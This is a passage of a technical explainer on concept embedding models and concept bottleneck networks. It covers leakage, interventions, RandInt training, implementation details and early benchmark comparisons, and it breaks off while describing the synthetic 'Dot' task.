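# Concept embedding models: representing each human-named concept with learned vectors

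## Scalar concept bottlenecks and the problem of missing concepts

A concept embedding model (CEM) is a neural network that uses human-named properties, called concepts, to reach its answer. Given a photograph of a bird, it first estimates whether the bird has white wings, a black beak and so on, and then predicts the species from those estimates. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) introduced the design. Earlier models represented each concept by a single number, which forced a choice between accurate answers and answers that a person could correct. To avoid that choice, a CEM represents each concept by learned vectors (lists of numbers).

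That choice arose in a slightly older family of models. An ordinary deep network goes directly from pixels to an answer. A radiologist using one cannot find out whether a narrow joint space led to its diagnosis, or correct it when a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, proposed building the radiologist's concepts into the network. Researchers had built such models for faces and animals in 2009, but end-to-end networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh and colleagues added a simple method for converting almost any modern network: resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and train each unit to match its concept.

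### One number per concept

The resulting model has two parts. A concept encoder, g, turns the input x into k numbers, one for each concept. A label predictor, f, turns those numbers into a predicted label, ŷ = f(g(x)). The layer of concept values is called a "bottleneck" because the label predictor receives nothing else. Any model with this structure is called a scalar concept bottleneck model (scalar CBM). Training needs examples that carry both a label y and a list of true concept values c, but at test time the model needs only the input.

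Engineers can train the two parts in three ways. Independent training fits them separately: the encoder learns to predict concepts from images, and the label predictor learns to predict labels from the *true* concepts. The parts meet only at test time, when estimates replace the true values. Sequential training fits the encoder first and then trains the label predictor on the encoder's estimates, mistakes included. Joint training fits both at once by minimising a combined loss:

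L = L_label(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σᵢ L_concept(gᵢ(x), cᵢ)

Each L measures how far a prediction is from the truth, and λ sets the weight of the concept loss relative to the label loss. The model becomes an ordinary network, with no training on the concepts, as λ falls towards zero, and approaches sequential training as λ grows without limit.

The number for each concept can take two forms. A Boolean value is 0 or 1, which the model gets by thresholding its estimate at 0.5. A soft value keeps the degree of confidence, either as a probability such as 0.83 or as a logit, the unbounded score from which the network computes that probability. Most published models use soft values, which are easier to train with but also carry unintended information.

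Koh and colleagues tested the recipe on knee x-rays and on Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species that most later work also uses. Each photograph comes with 312 yes-or-no attributes, of which they kept 112. Because the attribute labels are noisy, they cleaned them by majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled black-winged. The 112 concepts fall into 28 groups, such as wing colour or beak shape.

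The joint model identified the right species 80.1% of the time, against 82.5% for an ordinary network. Independent and sequential training gave about 76%. On the x-rays, the bottleneck model did slightly better than the ordinary network, with a typical error of 0.418 against 0.441 on a severity scale from 0 to 3. The bottleneck models got about 3% of bird attributes wrong. When Koh and colleagues used a simple linear classifier to predict the same attributes from the internal activations of a trained ordinary network, 9% were wrong.

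In 2020, adding a bottleneck seemed to reduce accuracy only slightly, but both tests had unusually good concepts. Radiologists use the ten x-ray concepts directly when they grade a knee, and the majority vote in CUB gives each species a fixed set of attributes that can be used to identify it.

### Correcting a concept

The main attraction of a bottleneck is that a person can intervene on it, which means replacing a predicted concept value with their own and running the label predictor again.

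Suppose that a scalar CBM, given a photograph of a raven, correctly predicts black plumage and a black beak but wrongly predicts a medium-sized body, and so returns "crow". A birder who can see that the bird is large sets "large" to 1 and "medium" to 0. Nothing else in the bottleneck changes, and the label predictor may now return "raven". Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use the same pair of birds to show how one concept can change a prediction. If the bottleneck holds logits, no natural value means "present", so Koh and colleagues set a concept that is present to the 95th percentile of its values on the training data, and one that is absent to the 5th.

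The person often can't correct the species directly because they don't know it. Wing colour is easier to see than species is to identify. A specialist could override the final answer, but Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* that the concepts and the answer may be linked in nonlinear ways the specialist doesn't know.

Experiments rarely use human experts. Instead, a program simulates the expert by replacing predicted concepts with their true labels, a few at a time, and researchers plot task accuracy against the number of concepts corrected, which gives an intervention curve. In CUB, the program corrects a whole group of related concepts at once, on the reasoning that a birder asked about wing colour would name the colour instead of answering a separate question for each possible colour. Simulated experts never make mistakes, so the curves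 overstate how much real experts would improve accuracy.

On the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On CUB, accuracy also rose substantially, but only after several groups of concepts were corrected, because the program picked groups at random and many were irrelevant to the bird in question. On the x-rays, independent training gave the best results once every concept had been corrected and slightly worse results before any correction. This is expected, since its label predictor had learned from true concept values, which interventions supply. A joint x-ray model with a very small λ got slightly worse when given the correct concepts, because its concept values had drifted away from the concepts they were named after. So even with good concepts, an accurate model could fail to benefit from corrections.

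### When the labels leave something out

A set of labelled concepts is incomplete if it leaves out information needed to determine the task label. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) gives the example of a list of animal attributes without "scales". A model that relies on this list will struggle to recognise reptiles, even if it predicts every listed attribute well. He regards incompleteness as the normal case, because concept labels cost money and nobody can foresee every concept that a future task will need.

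Information theory puts the same idea in one expression. Write I(Y; X | C) for the information about the label Y that remains in the input X once the concepts C are known. In full,

I(Y; X | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | X, C),

where H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the label for someone who knows only the concepts. The second is what remains after that person also looks at the image. If the difference is near zero, the concepts are complete and the image has nothing to add. If it is large, a model that passes only true concept values to its label predictor throws useful evidence away.

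The loss is easy to count in a task built from CelebA, a large collection of celebrity face photographs, each labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues took the eight attributes most evenly split between yes and no, and wrote each face's answers as an eight-digit binary number. That number is the face's class label, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible classes. They supplied only the first six attributes as concepts.

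If a model predicts those six concepts perfectly and their values are 101101, the full string could be 10110100, 10110101, 10110110 or 10110111, which are classes 180, 181, 182 and 183. If the two missing attributes are evenly split and independent of each other and of the first six, the four classes are equally likely and the best possible accuracy is 25%. In the terms of the formula, the photograph contains two bits of label information that the six concepts lack, one for each missing attribute, provided that it shows both attributes clearly.

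Real faces do not satisfy that condition because their attributes are correlated. People who smile, for example, often have their mouths open. An attribute can be evenly split over the whole collection and still be unevenly split among faces that share the same six values. The best strategy is then to pick the most common of the four candidates, and the ceiling becomes the average of that candidate's share over all combinations of the six concepts. If one missing attribute is present in 70% of the matching faces and the other in 60%, independently, the most common candidate accounts for 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of them. The most common of four classes always has a share of at least 25%, so correlations can only raise the ceiling above that. They clearly matter here, since Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, found only 230 of the 256 classes in the training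 images, in very unequal numbers.

In the same paper, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured the effect of missing concepts more cleanly by deleting most of the concepts from two datasets with rich concept lists. They cut CUB from 28 groups of concepts to 7, which left 22 concepts. The other dataset, Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), has about 37,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal and 85 attributes such as "stripes", "flippers" and "fierce", of which they kept nine. As in CUB, all animals of one class share the same attribute values. For each version, they trained a scalar CBM (joint training, soft values) and an ordinary network without concepts.

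| Task | Labelled concepts | Scalar CBM accuracy | Ordinary network accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 112 | 71.0% | 71.2% |
| CUB, reduced | 22 | 56.5% | 71.4% |
| AwA2 | 85 | 87.5% | 89.2% |
| AwA2, reduced | 9 | 76.3% | 89.3% |
| CelebA | 6 | 24.2% | 25.4% |

The bottleneck lowers accuracy by at most two percentage points with full concept lists, but by about 15 points on the birds and 13 on the animals with short lists. The photographs and labels are the same in both versions, so the missing concepts are the obvious cause of the larger drop.

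The CelebA row is harder to interpret. The 25% ceiling assumes perfect knowledge of the six concepts, which the model does not have, so its score of 24.2% does not show that the ceiling is what limits it. If the model got each concept right 85% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all six right for only 38% of faces, and a one-in-four guess on those faces would give a score of about 9%. The model must therefore score higher partly because some classes are more common than others. The ordinary network, which has no bottleneck, does barely better. The task uses only one in twelve of the original photographs, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, which probably limits every model. CelebA therefore illustrates the problem well but is weaker evidence of how large it is.

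### Leakage

The ceiling also assumes that a concept's number encodes only that concept. Soft values break this assumption through leakage, which is information in a concept's representation beyond what the concept's true value carries. For example, suppose that values of 0.83 and 0.91 for "white wings" both mean that the bird probably has white wings, but 0.91 tends to occur with gulls. The exact value then gives the label predictor information about the species that the presence of white wings does not.

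Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that predicted concept probabilities can carry information that the true concept values don't. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and removed every 4 and every 5. They then trained a model on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", both false for every remaining image, and trained a second model to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first model's two probabilities. The true concept values are the same for every image, so they would have given only 50% accuracy, but the second model reached 69%. The first model never had access to the odd-even labels. However, its probability for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits, and that distance carries some information about the image's shape.

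Joint training makes the effect much stronger because it rewards the encoder for passing on any information that helps predict the label. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent quantities and trained a model to predict whether at least two were positive, with only the signs of the first two as concepts. Those signs determine the answer when they agree but not when they differ. A network given the true signs scored an AUC of 0.875, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained bottleneck scored 0.999 with the same two concepts, because it had encoded the third sign in the decimals of their predicted values.

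This lets the model recover what the labels left out, but it causes two problems. First, the explanation becomes misleading. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that even if a model's predicted probability of "increased tremors" is a strong sign of Parkinson's disease, tremors themselves may not be. Second, a person who corrects a concept by replacing 0.83 with 1 erases whatever else the 0.83 encoded. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues saw this in their 2025 experiments on the reduced versions of CUB and AwA2, where scalar models with logits in the bottleneck lost accuracy as they received more *correct* concept values.

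### Adding units without labels

When the concepts leave out information the label depends on, the direct remedy is to give the network another way to represent it. Koh and colleagues had already suggested a side channel from input to label, but warned that it might also encode the concept a person is trying to correct. Mahinpei and colleagues tested a bottleneck with extra units that have no concept labels, hoping these would capture the missing information and keep it out of the labelled units. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues later named this design the hybrid CBM. Its k labelled units and its extra units are trained jointly, because the extra units have no labels to train on.

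When Mahinpei and colleagues added one free unit in the three-sign experiment, the labelled units still leaked. The free unit should have learned the third sign, but it did not do so consistently across training runs, and it sometimes picked up information about the two signs that already had their own units.

Hybrid bottlenecks were effective at restoring lost accuracy. In the 2025 experiments, a hybrid reached 72.1% on the reduced CUB task, compared with 56.5% for the scalar model. But hybrids undermined the purpose of bottlenecks, which was to let a person improve the model's predictions by correcting its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found in 2022 that such corrections had little effect on a hybrid's accuracy. Hybrids were more accurate than scalar models at first, but less accurate once a person had corrected several concepts.

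The arithmetic of the label predictor shows why. It is often a single linear layer, which gives each class y a score

score(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ ĉᵢ + Σⱼ vⱼ uⱼ (plus a constant),

where the ĉᵢ are the predicted concepts, the uⱼ are the free units, and the weights w and v differ from class to class. Correcting concept i changes the score by wᵢ(cᵢ − ĉᵢ), which can never exceed the size of wᵢ when concept values lie between 0 and 1. Joint training does nothing to keep wᵢ large. The free units can learn everything relevant to the label, including what the concepts already express, and the label predictor can then rely on them almost entirely. The hybrids of 2022 had plenty of room for this: on CUB, 1,680 free units stood beside 112 labelled ones.

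In the raven example, the birder's correction from "medium" to "large" changes two numbers. The free units still hold whatever in the photograph suggested a crow, and the answer stays "crow". The label predictor was also never trained on such a conflict, because both sets of units came from the same image in every training example and no human correction contradicted the free units.

Espinosa Zarlenga reports that hybrids with few free units can respond to corrections about as well as independently trained scalar models, and that changing the training loss can make large hybrids respond too. In 2022, though, the available choices were a scalar bottleneck that lost accuracy when concepts were missing and a hybrid that largely failed to respond to corrections. The concept embedding model keeps the hybrid's extra capacity but divides it among the concepts, giving each one two vectors, so correcting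 a concept replaces a whole vector.

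## How a concept embedding model works

A CEM computes two vectors from the input for each concept. The active embedding, c⁺, represents the concept as present, and the inactive embedding, c⁻, represents it as absent. Each is a list of m numbers with no individual names. The model also estimates the probability p that the concept is present, and blends the two vectors, weighting c⁺ by p and c⁻ by 1 − p, before it predicts the label. A person who corrects the concept sets p to 1 or 0, which leaves only one vector in the blend.

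### From photograph to label

An ordinary image network, called the backbone, first condenses the input x into a short list of numbers, h. For their 2022 bird and face tasks, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used a ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer network, already trained on other images. They changed its last layer so that h has 16 numbers.

Each concept i has two small layers of its own, which turn the code into the two embeddings:

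c⁺ᵢ = a(W⁺ᵢ h + b⁺ᵢ)

c⁻ᵢ = a(W⁻ᵢ h + b⁻ᵢ)

Training sets the weights W and the constants b. The function a is a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small positive constant. A deeper network could also generate the embeddings, but a single layer keeps the number of parameters down when a task has many concepts.

A scoring function then places the two embeddings end to end and computes the concept probability:

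pᵢ = σ(W_s [c⁺ᵢ, c⁻ᵢ] + b_s)

σ is the sigmoid, which converts any number into a probability. All concepts share the same W_s and b_s, so the embeddings for "white wings" and "black beak" have to encode the concepts' presence in the same coordinates, although each concept has its own layers for producing its embeddings. With 16-number embeddings, the scoring function has 32 weights and one constant.

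The probability serves as the mixing weight:

ĉᵢ = pᵢ c⁺ᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) c⁻ᵢ

Finally, the model joins the k mixed vectors into one bottleneck of k·m numbers, and a linear label predictor computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each class. These are the sizes for CUB, with 112 concepts and m = 16:

| Operation | Result on CUB |
|---|---|
| Backbone | a code of 16 numbers |
| Embedding layers | 224 embeddings of 16 numbers each |
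| Scoring function | 112 concept probabilities |
| Mixing | 112 vectors of 16 numbers each |
| Joining | a bottleneck of 1,792 numbers |
| Label predictor | 200 species scores |

All 1,792 numbers in the bottleneck are computed from the same 16-number code, so together they contain no more information about the photograph than the code does. In their 2025 experiments, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used a wider code, the 512 numbers in the second-to-last layer of a smaller ResNet.

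A user reads the concept probabilities as the explanation of a prediction, but the label predictor receives only the mixed vectors. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a CEM by this separation. In this definition, the last part of the model receives a representation of each concept, and a separate function computes from that representation the degree to which the concept is present. Every scalar CBM therefore counts as a CEM whose representations have one number each. The definition is broader than the usual one, which covers only models that mix two embeddings.

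### The training loss

All parts of the model train together, on a loss of the same form as that of a jointly trained scalar CBM:

L = L_task(y, ŷ) + α · L_concept(c, p)

L_task penalises wrong labels. L_concept is the cross-entropy between the true concept values and the predicted probabilities. For a concept that is present, it equals −ln p, where p is the predicted probability, so it is 2.3 when p = 0.1 and 0.1 when p = 0.9. The weight α has the same role as λ in the scalar model. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues set it to 5 for the birds and 1 for the faces. Most bird concepts are absent from most photographs, so a model could get a low concept loss by nearly always predicting "absent". To prevent this, they weighted the concept loss to correct for the imbalance.

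The concept loss constrains the embeddings only loosely, because it depends on a pair of embeddings through a single weighted sum of the pair's 32 numbers. The pair can change in 31 independent directions without changing p. Training on the task loss can use those directions to encode other information in the photograph that helps identify the species. In a scalar CBM, any such information must share one number with the concept's value.

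The mixing rule determines which vector stands for "present". The concept loss doesn't, because the scoring function takes both vectors at once and would work equally well if they swapped places. The closer p is to 1, the more of c⁺ reaches the label predictor, so the task loss shapes c⁺ mainly on images where the model detects the concept, and c⁻ mainly on the rest.

### What a correction changes

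Take a small model with two-number embeddings, one concept ("white wings") and one yes-or-no label ("gull"). Its label predictor has the weights w = (1, −1) and no constant, and its output is a logit, with positive values favouring "gull". For photograph A, the model computes c⁺ = (3, 1), c⁻ = (1, 2) and p = 0.1. The mixed vector is

0.1 · (3, 1) + 0.9 · (1, 2) = (1.2, 1.9),

and the logit is 1.2 − 1.9 = −0.7, which corresponds to a 33% probability of a gull. A birder can see that the wings are white and sets p to 1. The mixed vector becomes (3, 1), the logit rises to 2.0, and the probability of a gull rises to 88%.

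Now take two more photographs with the same p and the same c⁻ but a different c⁺.

| Photograph | c⁺ | c⁻ | p | Logit before correction | Logit after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.1 | −0.7 | 2.0 |
| B | (2, 2) | (1, 2) | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| C | (1, 3) | (1, 2) | 0.1 | −1.1 | −2.0 |

The same correction makes a gull likely in A, gives even odds in B and makes a gull less likely in C. All three can have the same p because the scoring function computes only a weighted sum. For example, with scoring weights of (0.5, 0.5, −1, −1) and a constant of −1.2, each pair scores −2.2, which the sigmoid converts to about 0.1.

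The general rule follows from subtracting the old logit from the new one:

w·c⁺ − w·(p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻) = (1 − p) · w·(c⁺ − c⁻)

This change is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 in photograph A, 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in B, and 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 in C. If the person marks the concept as absent instead, the change is −p · w·(c⁺ − c⁻). With many classes, each class has its own w, so one correction can raise some scores and lower others.

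A scalar CBM is a special case of this rule. *Learning to Receive Help* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues, 2023) uses a single intervention formula for both kinds of model, with the embeddings fixed at c⁺ = 1 and c⁻ = 0 for a scalar CBM. Substituting these values gives a change of (1 − p) · w, where w is now a single number, fixed after training. The photograph affects the change only through p, so if white wings count towards "gull" in one photograph, they count towards it in every photograph.

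In a CEM, both the size and the direction of the change depend on the photograph. This can be useful because white wings may suggest a gull when the bird has one kind of beak and a different species when it has another. A linear label predictor with scalar concepts cannot represent this interaction. However, a CEM's label predictor weights no longer show how a concept counts for or against a species, and a birder cannot predict what a correction will do.

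The effects of correcting several concepts add up, because the label predictor is linear and correcting one concept does not change the others. If a birder marks the wings as black, the estimate for "black tail" does not change, even if the two usually occur together. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore distinguish these corrections from interventions in causal models, where changing one variable also changes the variables that depend on it.

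A correction in a CEM replaces 16 numbers in the bottleneck, compared with one in a hybrid of the same width, but the architecture does not guarantee that the correction has any effect. If w·(c⁺ − c⁻) is zero for every class, both embeddings give the same scores, so changing p does nothing. The concept loss would not prevent this, because the scoring function could still compute an accurate p from directions that the label predictor ignores.

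### After every concept is corrected

Once a person has corrected all k concepts, a scalar CBM predicts from the true concept values alone, so its accuracy cannot exceed the limit set by the missing concepts.

In a CEM, the same corrections select the embedding c⁺ᵢ(x) for each concept that is present and c⁻ᵢ(x) for each that is absent. The backbone computes both embeddings from the photograph x, so the photograph still determines the numbers in whichever one reaches the label predictor. For example, with "white wings" set to 1 in both photographs A and B, and no other concepts to correct, the logits are still 2.0 for A and 0 for B.

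The 25% ceiling in the CelebA task therefore does not apply to a CEM. It can separate the four classes that share the concept values 101101 if its embeddings encode the two missing attributes. Let B be the bottleneck after every correction. For a scalar CBM, I(Y; B | C) is zero because B contains only the concept values C. For a CEM, it can be as high as I(Y; X | C), which is all the information about the label Y that the input X contains and the concepts leave out.

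Among images with the same true concepts, a fully corrected CEM applies a linear layer to the code h, then a leaky ReLU, then another linear layer. This is a small ordinary neural network, with 1,792 hidden units on CUB, and the concept values only determine which 112 of the 224 embeddings it uses. This network accounts for the extra accuracy, but it also means that a complete and correct list of concepts explains only part of the prediction.

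Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues made the same comparison in 2025. They described corrections to a scalar CBM as "global constant changes", the same for every input, whereas a CEM retains information from the input after every correction. That information can be harmful when the image is noisy or unfamiliar.

### RandInt

To make corrections more effective, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added a training procedure called RandInt. On each training pass, it independently replaces each concept's p with the true value with a probability of 0.25. The label predictor then receives c⁺ or c⁻ unmixed, as it would after a human correction. On CUB, this happens to 28 of the 112 concepts on average. At test time, the model uses its own probabilities unless a person corrects them.

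The benefit comes from the gradients. Training adjusts each number in a network according to its gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if that number changed slightly. Write g for the gradient of the task loss with respect to the mixed vector ĉ. The mixing rule passes it back to the quantities that make up ĉ:

| Quantity | Task gradient on an ordinary pass | Task gradient under RandInt, concept present |
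|---|---|---|
| c⁺ | p · g | g |
| c⁻ | (1 − p) · g | 0 |
| p | g·(c⁺ − c⁻) | 0 |

When RandInt intervenes on an absent concept, c⁻ receives the full gradient from the task loss and c⁺ receives none. RandInt doesn't change the concept loss, whose gradient still reaches both embeddings through the scoring function.

Corrections matter most when the model is wrong about a concept, for example when white wings are present but p is only 0.1. In a training pass where RandInt does not intervene, c⁺ then directly receives a tenth of the task gradient and c⁻ receives nine tenths, so the task loss mostly trains c⁻ even though a correction would select c⁺. When RandInt replaces p with the true value of 1, c⁺ receives all of the direct gradient.

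Suppose photograph B does show a gull. With the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, the gradient at the logit is the predicted probability minus 1. On an ordinary pass, the logit is −0.9, the predicted probability is 0.29 and the gradient is −0.71. Only a tenth of that gradient, about 0.07 in size for each coordinate, reaches c⁺ through the mixture. Under RandInt, the logit is 0 and the gradient is −0.5, but all of it reaches c⁺, so the adjustment is about seven times as strong. This adjustment raises the first coordinate of c⁺ and lowers the second, moving it from (2, 2) towards the (3, 1) of photograph A, where the correction worked well.

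When RandInt replaces a concept's p with a constant, it also blocks the task gradient through p on that pass. On an ordinary pass, the task loss can raise or lower p to improve the label prediction, whether or not the concept is present, and only the concept loss counteracts this. The task gradient through p also reaches the two embeddings, because p is computed from them.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compare RandInt to dropout, a standard method that switches off random units during training. With k concepts, there are 2ᵏ possible patterns of replaced and unreplaced probabilities, and training in effect averages over the models these patterns define. They chose a rate of 0.25 because higher rates slightly reduced accuracy when no concepts were corrected, while the gains from corrections levelled off around that value. They kept this rate for CEMs in their 2025 experiments.

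RandInt still doesn't fully match real use. On CUB, a training pass almost always replaces between about 14 and 42 concepts, while a person starts with none corrected and may go on to correct all of them. The mismatch is smaller than it looks, since replacing a p that was already close to the true value changes little. In 2023, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues criticised RandInt for penalising a wrong label equally however many concepts have been corrected, and for treating every concept as equally likely to be corrected.

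Scalar models can use RandInt too, but they have no embeddings for it to improve because their c⁺ and c⁻ are the constants 1 and 0. When RandInt replaces a concept's value, the task gradient stops at the bottleneck, so only the label predictor can learn from that concept on that pass. If the concept set is complete, the result resembles independent training, more closely as the replacement rate approaches 1. If the set is incomplete, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues expected RandInt to act like dropout and make the label predictor rely less on any single concept, which can weaken the effect of corrections. Consistent with this account, RandInt helped scalar models slightly on CUB and hurt them on CelebA in their tests.

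### Computational cost

A CEM takes only slightly longer to train than a scalar CBM. On CUB and CelebA, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that each epoch, or pass through the training data, took less than 10% longer. They found no statistically significant difference in the number of epochs needed. RandInt adds almost no training time, because multiplying the concept probabilities by a random mask is enough to apply it.

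A CEM has only slightly more parameters than a scalar CBM. In the 2022 model for CUB, the 224 embedding layers have 60,928 parameters in total, and the label predictor has 358,600, compared with 22,600 for the label predictor in a scalar CBM. The additions are roughly 2% of the size of the ResNet-34 backbone, which has about 21 million parameters. Prediction times are also similar. In the 2025 experiments, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured 1.437 milliseconds per CUB image for a CEM, 1.394 for a hybrid and 1.386 for a scalar CBM.

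These figures depend on the size of the task. The label predictor needs a weight for every combination of concept, embedding coordinate and class, so 1,000 concepts and 1,000 classes would require 16 million weights with m = 16. Widening the code h from 16 to 512 numbers would increase the embedding layers for CUB to about 1.8 million parameters. Larger embeddings are seldom worth the extra parameters, since the 2022 tests found little benefit beyond 8 to 16 numbers per embedding.

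### Software

The original code is public, and its default settings largely match the paper: embeddings of 16 numbers, leaky ReLU, a shared scoring function and a RandInt rate of 0.25. The main exception is the weight of the concept loss, which is 0.01 in the instructions provided with the code, 500 times smaller than the weight Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used for CUB. Anyone reproducing the paper has to set this weight by hand.

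CEMs are also part of PyTorch Concepts (PyC), an open-source library for concept-based models. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) credits several developers for the library, including three co-authors of the 2022 CEM paper. The model class, in PyTorch Concepts' *Source code for torch_concepts.nn.modules.high.models.cem*, accepts yes-or-no concepts, concepts with several values, and continuous concepts. A concept such as wing colour can have one embedding for each colour, weighted by that colour's predicted probability. In the 2022 experiments, each colour was a separate yes-or-no concept with two embeddings. The documentation for the class gives a default embedding size of 16, but the code sets it to 8. The listed settings do not include a RandInt rate.

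For each yes-or-no concept, the PyTorch Concepts library computes a single embedding and predicts the concept from it. The mixing layer, in *Source code for torch_concepts.nn.modules.low.predictors.mix*, then splits that embedding into an active and an inactive one, using one linear layer and a leaky ReLU shared by all yes-or-no concepts. The original 2022 model used the same mixing rule and linear label predictor, but it computed the concept probability from the two embeddings being mixed.

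In *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, Barbiero (2026) computes concept probabilities from the code in two lines of PyTorch, the programming framework that both implementations use. The first line computes all the embeddings in one multiplication, and the second scores them with shared weights. This version also differs slightly from the original because it scores the vector for each state of a concept separately instead of scoring the pair together.

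Such differences matter when comparing published results, because models with the same name may have different parts. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026), for example, used PyC for all its concept-based models and trained them on features that a backbone had computed in advance. Its CEM had 16-number embeddings, like the original, but used a small multilayer network instead of a linear label predictor. For continuous concepts, which have no "present" and "absent" states to mix, it multiplied each concept's embedding by the predicted value, so that correcting the value would still change the bottleneck.

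## The first tests against scalar and hybrid bottlenecks

In 2022, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared the CEM with scalar bottlenecks, a hybrid bottleneck and an ordinary network on three synthetic tasks and two collections of photographs. The CEM beat the scalar models by the widest margins on two of the synthetic tasks. Much of that lead came from the linear label predictor, which handicaps scalar models even when no concept is missing.

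### Design of the comparison

One scalar model passed on Boolean values and the other passed on soft probabilities. All the bottleneck models were trained jointly, with a linear label predictor and the same concept-loss weight within each task, but only the CEM used RandInt. The hybrid had as many bottleneck units as the CEM, and the ordinary network was the same hybrid with a concept-loss weight of zero. The scalar models had the same backbone but only one number per concept. In the synthetic tasks, each embedding had 128 numbers, so with two concepts the scalar bottleneck held 2 numbers and the CEM's held 256.

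The scores below are average label accuracies over five training runs with different random seeds.

| Task | Ordinary network | Scalar, Boolean | Scalar, soft | Hybrid | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 99.3% | 51.3% | 51.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Trigonometry | 98.5% | 77.8% | 98.4% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Dot | 97.6% | 48.0% | 48.2% | 96.7% | 97.1% |
| CUB | 73.4% | 67.1% | 73.0% | 70.7% | 77.1% |
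| CelebA | 26.8% | 24.2% | 25.1% | 30.2% | 30.6% |

Some of the 95% confidence intervals that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues published are too narrow to be right. The hybrid's interval on XOR runs from 99.23% to 99.23%, which would require all five runs to have the same score. The scores must have differed, because the test set had 600 examples and no whole number of correct answers out of 600 gives 99.23%.

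### XOR

In the XOR task, the input is a point (x₁, x₂) in a unit square. The two concepts are whether x₁ exceeds 0.5 and whether x₂ exceeds 0.5, and the label is 1 if exactly one of them is true. The concepts fully determine the label, so missing information cannot explain why the scalar models scored only 51%.

The linear label predictor explains it. It computes a score w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b and answers 1 if the score is positive. To be right on all four combinations of concepts, it would need

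b < 0, w₁ + b > 0, w₂ + b > 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding the first and the last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, so no choice of weights satisfies both.

A linear rule can still score 75% by answering 1 if either concept is present, which is right for three of the four combinations. Training does not find this rule because it minimises cross-entropy, not the number of mistakes. Neither concept helps by itself, since the label is 1 half the time whether that concept is present or absent. The linear predictor with the lowest cross-entropy therefore has all its weights at zero and gives every input a probability of 50%. Small imbalances in the training sample then determine its predictions, and accuracy ends up near chance.

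A soft scalar model could in theory solve the task by distorting its concept values. For example, it could output 0.51 and 0.51 when both concepts are present, 1 and 0.49 when only one is, and 0 and 0 when neither is. The sums are 1.02, 1.49 and 0, so a threshold at 1.25 picks out the cases where only one concept is present. Every concept value is still on the correct side of 0.5. The trained models did not reach such a solution. The concept loss penalises the distortion, and the task loss has almost no influence on the concept values while the label predictor's weights are near zero.

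Replacing the linear layer with a small nonlinear network largely solves this kind of problem without embeddings. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) used a similar task, in which pictures of one to four coloured shapes were classified by whether they contained an orange square or a blue circle. Given perfect concept values, a linear layer classified 76.6% of the pictures correctly, and a network with one hidden layer of 16 units classified 95.3% correctly. The CEM's 48-point lead on XOR is therefore not evidence that scalar concepts lack information.

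### Trigonometry

The second task adapts an experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues. Three independent, normally distributed quantities, h₁, h₂ and h₃, generate seven input features. The concepts are the signs of these three quantities, and the label indicates whether h₁ + h₂ is positive.

Here the concepts are incomplete. When h₁ and h₂ have the same sign, which happens half the time, the signs determine the label. When the signs differ, the label depends on which quantity has the larger absolute value, so predictions from the concepts are right only half the time. The best accuracy from the true concept values is therefore 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%. The Boolean model scored 77.8%, but an excess of that size could easily occur by chance with 600 test examples.

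The soft scalar model had the same three concepts and scored 98.4%, level with the CEM. It beat the Boolean model because of leakage, meaning that its probabilities carry more information than whether each concept is true. The further h₁ is above zero, the higher the probability the model can assign to h₁ being positive, so the probability also reveals the size of h₁. If each probability follows a sigmoid, ĉ = σ(a·h) with the same positive a, then ĉ₁ + ĉ₂ exceeds 1 exactly when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 0, and a linear label predictor can compute the label perfectly from ĉ₁ and ĉ₂. A soft scalar bottleneck can therefore sometimes predict labels accurately even when the concept set is incomplete.

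### Dot

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed the third task to favour embeddings over soft values. Each example consists of two random vectors in the plane, v₁ and v₂, and the model receives their sum and difference. The label is 1 if v₁·v₂ > 0, meaning the vectors are less than 90° apart. The first concept is whether v₁ points broadly towards (1, 1), and the second is whether v₂ points broadly towards (−1, −1).

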